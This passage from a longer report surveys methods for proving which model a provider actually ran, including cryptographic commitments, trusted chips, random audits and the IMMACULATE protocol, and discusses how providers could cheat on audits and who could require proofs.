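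CommitLLM, by Carrone, Kingston and colleagues, is another method for models with public weights. The provider keeps using its normal software and commits to records as it runs the model, which adds 12 to 14 percent to its work. A customer can then check an answer on an ordinary processor. For Llama 70B this takes 1.3 milliseconds per token, or about 0.4 seconds for 300 tokens.

Pal and colleagues instead hide three test tokens in a prompt that the user's software has encrypted. The user already knows which values a genuine copy of the model gives for those tokens, and the provider cannot tell them apart from the rest. This catches a substitute model. A provider that skipped one token of a 100-token prompt would still pass about 97 percent of the time, but it would save little. The method also needs public weights and a way to run the model on encrypted text, which is slow.

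*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for secret models. The provider first commits to all the intermediate values. The checker then picks a few random paths through the network, from the output back to the input, and the provider reveals the values and weights along them. The table compares this method with zkLLM, an earlier zero-knowledge system, using Anchuri and colleagues' measurements on Llama-2-7B.

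| | zkLLM | Random paths |
|---|---|---|
| Time to produce | 388.3 s | 5.8 ms to commit, plus 0.007 ms per value revealed |
| Size of proof | 183 kB | About 3.4 MB |
| Time to check | 2.36 s | 12.44 ms |

The guarantee is weaker because it relies on different models producing noticeably different values along most paths. Anchuri and colleagues tried several ways of faking the values, and the checks detected them all, but somebody may find one that they miss. Each check also reveals some of the model's weights, so a provider that keeps its weights secret would want to limit the number of checks.

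### Chips that sign what they ran

A trusted execution environment is a sealed-off part of a computer. The chip encrypts its memory, so that even the owner of the machine should not be able to read it, and signs a hash of the software loaded into it with a key that the manufacturer built in. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use such environments to connect a safety test to later answers:

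1. The provider loads its encrypted model, and an auditor loads encrypted test questions. Neither sees the other's material.
2. The model takes the test inside the environment. The chip signs a statement that links the hash of the model, the hash of the test and the score, and this goes into a public log.
3. When a customer later asks a question, the software compares the hash of the model it has loaded with the one in the log, and stops if they differ.
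4. The customer receives the answer with a signed statement that links the model, the question, the answer and the test score.

If the man had such a statement, he could show a regulator that the advice to double his dose came from a model with a good score. Schnabl and colleagues mention this use and compare it to proving in court which model was controlling a car when it crashed.

The prototype ran a compressed Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters in a protected environment on Amazon's hardware. It wrote 1.84 tokens a second, so a 300-token answer would take almost three minutes. An ordinary graphics chip wrote 202 tokens a second and cost $0.12 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $5.80 in the protected environment. Most of the difference arises because the protected environment had no graphics chip. Newer graphics chips have protected modes, and a published measurement on Nvidia's H100 found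 a slowdown of about 20 percent. That makes protected hardware the cheapest way to provide proof for every answer from a secret model.

These proofs require trusting the chip's manufacturer. In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, Gloria Z (2026) explains that anyone who has a chip's key, or can certify a new one, could in principle sign statements about software that never ran. Outsiders cannot inspect how a manufacturer designs its chips or stores the keys. In the prototype, the manufacturer was Amazon, which also owns the machines. A provider could run the same model on chips from several manufacturers, so that a court could choose which signature to believe. However, a flaw in any one manufacturer's chips could then leak the model.

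Even a chip that works correctly signs only what it measured, so the provider can alter an unmeasured setting that affects the model's behaviour without changing the hash. Gloria Z considers this perhaps the most likely failure, and cites a security firm's audit of WhatsApp's system that found weaknesses of this kind. The operator can also start a second environment on the same machine with a different model. A customer who insists on a signed statement for their own answer is protected against this, but a regulator who sees only the signed answers cannot tell how many unsigned ones the provider sent.

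### How many answers to check

A proof that takes 50 times as long as the answer is too expensive for every request, but may be affordable for a random few. If a provider cheats on a share f of its requests, and an auditor checks k of them at random, the chance of catching it at least once is

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

If the provider cheats on 1 percent of requests, 300 checks catch it with a probability of 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent. As with the sampled chat logs, the size of the service hardly affects this probability.

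If each check detects cheating, when it occurs, only with probability d, f·d replaces f. The table gives the number of checks needed for a 95 percent chance of catching the provider.

| Share of requests with cheating | Every check works (d = 1) | One check in 100 works (d = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 2,995 |
| 1% | 299 | About 30,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | About 300,000 |

All of this requires the provider to commit to its answers and calculations before it learns which ones the auditor will check. Otherwise it could calculate only those correctly.

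Lim and Yong found a way to cheat when the provider's own commitments determine which parts of a calculation it must prove. The provider can make up some values, commit to them, see which parts are selected, and start again if those include the made-up values. On GPT-2, each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds. If a check would normally catch the fake 95 percent of the time, the provider would need about 20 attempts on average, or a quarter of a second. They therefore want an independent service to record exactly one commitment per request before releasing the random number that selects the parts.

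A proof that covers only a small sample of a calculation can easily miss a fault. In one test, a calculation by Llama-2-70B was divided into 163 parts, and proving the first, the last and three random ones took 21 minutes. If exactly one of the other 161 parts was false, the random sample had a 1.9 percent chance of including it. Finding it with 95 percent probability would take 160 such audits, with the same fault present each time.

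### IMMACULATE

Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *IMMACULATE*, combine random checks with recorded values to audit a secret model. They want to catch a provider that swaps in a cheaper model, compresses the model more than it admits, or bills for more tokens than it used. The protocol works like this:

1. The provider publishes a hash of the full-precision model.
2. For every request, it runs its normal version of the model and records the scores that the model gave to possible next tokens. It sends the customer the answer, the number of tokens and a hash of the recorded scores.
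3. An auditor sends questions that look like any customer's. After receiving an answer, the auditor reveals who they are and demands a proof.
4. The provider runs the full-precision model over the same question, forcing it to choose the same tokens as before, and calculates how far its scores are from the recorded ones at each token.
5. It sends the auditor these distances, with a proof that they are correct and that the recorded scores match the hash it sent earlier.
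6. The auditor flags the answer if too many of the distances are large.

The fourth step makes the full-precision model follow the original words, so the auditor can compare the scores token by token. Otherwise, a tiny rounding difference can lead the model to choose another word, after which the two texts have little in common.

The distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. Suppose the full-precision model gives "10" a probability of 0.60 and "20" a probability of 0.40, while the recorded scores imply 0.45 and 0.55. The distance is (0.15 + 0.15)/2, or 0.15. For an honestly run LLaMA3-70B, only 0.017 percent of distances were above 0.1. The share was 1.7 percent for a compressed version and 11 percent for a much smaller model from the same family.

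Guo and colleagues tested four models on three sets of questions. They set the limits so that, by their estimate, fewer than one honest answer in 100,000 would trigger a flag.

| Claimed model | What the provider ran | Chance that one check catches it |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | LLaMA3-8B | 42–99% |
| Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-14B | 96–97% |
| LLaMA3-70B | Compressed version | 5.3–9.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | Compressed version | 1.3–3.6% |
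| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Compressed version | 2.0–5.0% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Compressed version | 3.0–10.3% |

They did not test overbilling, but argue mathematically that it is a special case of running a different model.

Since one check usually misses compression, the auditor needs thousands. Guo and colleagues suggest running 3,000 checks a day and accusing the provider if at least four are flagged. An honest provider would be falsely accused on less than one day in ten million. That figure depends on an extrapolation, because none of the few thousand honest answers they tested triggered a flag. They assume that a dishonest provider cheats on at least 10 percent of requests. If a check detects cheating 1 percent of the time when it is present, such a provider has about a 35 percent chance of being accused on any given day, and will almost certainly be accused within a month.

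A provider that cheated on only 1 percent of requests would usually escape detection under this rule, because it would collect four flags in a day only about once every ten years. Adding up the results over a month makes such cheating easier to detect. Over 90,000 checks, this provider would collect about nine flags on average, and an honest one at most 0.9. An auditor who accused any provider with six or more flags would catch the cheat in 88 percent of months and wrongly accuse an honest provider about once in 240 years.

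Recording and hashing the scores reduced the number of requests the service could handle by 0.3 percent for the two dense models, and by 0.9 and 1.0 percent for the other two. The reported overhead of under 1 percent refers to this reduction and excludes the proofs, each of which took 400 to 900 times as long as the original answer. The prototype produced the proofs in a trusted execution environment on an Intel processor instead of using zero-knowledge proofs, so the auditor has to trust Intel, despite the abstract's claim of auditing without trusted hardware. A zero-knowledge proof could replace the trusted execution environment, but it would take more computation.

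Random checks would almost never include the man's conversation. But every answer comes with a hash of its scores, so he could request a proof of his own answer as long as the provider hadn't yet deleted the scores. That single check would probably detect a much smaller model, but probably not a compressed version of the stated model.

The protocol is also designed to catch a provider that cheats to save money. It works only if the provider cannot tell the auditor's questions from those of customers. A provider that used a cheaper model only for medical questions would pass every check if the auditor never asked about medicine.

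### What a valid proof leaves open

A proof that the committed weights produced the dangerous advice "take 20 milligrams" shows that the model can give such advice. But valid proofs for a million harmless answers would not show that the model is safe, so proofs cannot replace tests of its behaviour.

The provider's hidden instructions are part of the prompt x, and the checker may not be allowed to read them. Song includes them in the same commitment as the weights, so the provider cannot swap them unnoticed. The proof would then show that the chatbot used the committed instructions, but these might include one never to send patients to a doctor. Someone has to read them to find out, for instance after a court orders their disclosure.

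A proof also doesn't show that the committed model is the one an evaluator tested. Lim and Yong write that a commitment binds particular weights, "not a marketing name". A provider could commit to a cheap model under an expensive model's name, and every proof would still be valid. To prevent this, evaluators should publish a commitment to the exact weights they tested, using the provider's method, so that anyone can compare the two. If METR or Apollo Research did so, a customer with a proof could tell whether the evaluator's findings applied to the model that produced the output.

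A compressed model has a different hash from the original, which complicates the comparison. Schnabl and colleagues have the chip compress the model and sign a statement linking the two hashes. This shows where the compressed model came from, but that model may still answer medical questions worse than the original, so the evaluator should test the version that customers use. Gloria Z warns that two quite different models could share a hash if the hashing method leaves out, for example, the order of the weights.

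### Who could require proofs

All of these methods require the provider's cooperation, unlike the statistical tests that anyone with an account can run. Gloria Z thinks it unrealistic to rely on governments to force companies to cooperate, especially soon, and puts more hope in companies' self-interest. Apple, Google and WhatsApp already use trusted execution environments to assure customers that nobody at the company can read their data, and similar technology could show which model answered. But privacy attracts customers, whereas proof of a harmful answer mostly helps the person suing, so companies may build the technology and leave out the proofs a court would want.

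Buyers are probably in the best position to insist on proofs for public models. Many companies offer the same Llama model, so a business that wants TOPLOC or CommitLLM records can switch providers if one refuses to supply them. The developer of a secret model has no competitors offering that model. A health service might still be a large enough customer to demand proofs, but a single pharmacy would not be.

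A licensing authority could record a commitment to the secret model it examined and make random checks a condition of the licence. Its approval would then no longer depend on the provider's word that the model had not changed. The checks would burden small providers more than large ones. Producing 3,000 IMMACULATE proofs a day takes as much running time as 1.2 to 2.7 million ordinary answers. That is at most 0.3 percent of the work of a provider with a billion requests a day, but more than the entire work of one with a million. The authority could let small providers spread their checks over several months.

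The authority would also have to decide what happens when a provider fails to deliver a proof. Lim and Yong leave that penalty to whoever runs the system, but the results depend on it. Suppose every check works, the provider cheats on 1 percent of requests, and the authority excuses up to three missing proofs in 300 as technical faults. The provider could withhold the proofs that would expose it and escape about 65 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent if no missing proofs were excused. To prevent this, the authority would have to count a missing proof as a failed one.
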